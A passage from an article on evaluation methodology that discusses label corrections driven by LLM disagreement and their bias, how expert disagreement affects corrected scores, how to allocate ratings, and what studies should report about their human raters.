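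The study found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. After the corrections, GPT-4 moved from third to first among nine models, and a smaller model, DeBERTa-v3, fell from second to eighth. Agreement between the two authors, measured by kappa, was 0.49 before they discussed their disagreements and 0.85 afterwards. Among crowd workers who labeled some of the same examples, it was only 0.07.

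The review could only correct labels in the LLMs' favor, because the authors never checked the examples on which the LLMs agreed with the original label. If both were wrong, the error stayed in the data and counted as a correct answer for the LLMs. GPT-4 was also one of the models used to select labels for review, so some of its rise may come from the procedure. The published percentages imply that the LLMs disagreed with about 182 labels and that the authors sided with the LLMs on about 84 of these, fewer than half.

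Later projects have used disagreements with models similarly, including Spörer's corrections to reference answers about annual reports and Huang and colleagues' work on research reports. This is an efficient way to find errors, but it can't show how many remain. To estimate that number, experts also need to check a random sample of undisputed labels.

### When the experts disagree

Lee and colleagues assume that human raters don't disagree or that researchers have a rule for resolving disagreement. Without such a rule, the corrected average can depend heavily on which expert researchers choose. Three psychiatrists scored chatbot responses, and if only one of them had been used, the corrected average for boundaries could have differed by as much as 1.69 points depending on which one it was.

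The standard error doesn't include this difference because it accounts for the random selection of outputs to score, but not for the researchers' choice of experts. A result of 3.70 ± 0.16 therefore estimates the average score that these particular analysts would have given to all 1,050 answers.

The correction moves the engineers' scores toward a stated expert standard, which may differ from the truth. This is useful if the standard suits the purpose. A bank that uses a model to assess loans could choose experienced lenders as its experts. If lenders and shareholders want different things from an answer, researchers can calculate corrected scores for each group and check whether both sets rank the models in the same order.

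Researchers can have the analysts resolve factual disagreements by checking the source, such as the consolidated income statement for Halden's revenue. When the analysts disagree on a matter of judgment, such as whether Halden borrows too much, researchers can keep both scores.

If analysts can give 200 ratings in total, one rating on each of 200 answers gives a more precise average than ratings from two analysts on each of 100. But the researchers need two ratings on at least some answers to measure how much the analysts disagree, so a reasonable compromise is to have two analysts score part of the sample and one score the rest.

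### What to report about raters

Readers can judge a human evaluation only if they know who the raters were and what they saw. Arawjo and Fiedler both provide reporting checklists for LLM judges, and much of their advice also applies to non-specialist raters. A study should report:

- each rater's education and work experience in the subject of the outputs, rather than just the word "expert", and whether any of the raters are authors of the study
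- the full rubric, the training, and agreement before any discussion
- what the raters could consult, how long they had, and whether they could answer "cannot judge"
- how many outputs each rater scored, and whether a score covers one answer or several
- how the researchers chose the expert sample, how many outputs it contains from each model, and whether the experts worked blind
- how far the experts agreed, and how the researchers combined their scores
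- the gap between raters and experts for each model and criterion, with a confidence interval, or sensitivity and specificity for yes-or-no labels
- the scores before and after correction, and the method of correction

Publishing the individual scores would let readers check most of the numbers. In Mohsin's case, it would have shown whether each rater scored 1,050 answers or 105 sets of ten. A study without an expert sample can still report the raters' background prominently, for instance by stating in the abstract that five engineers without financial training rated the answers.
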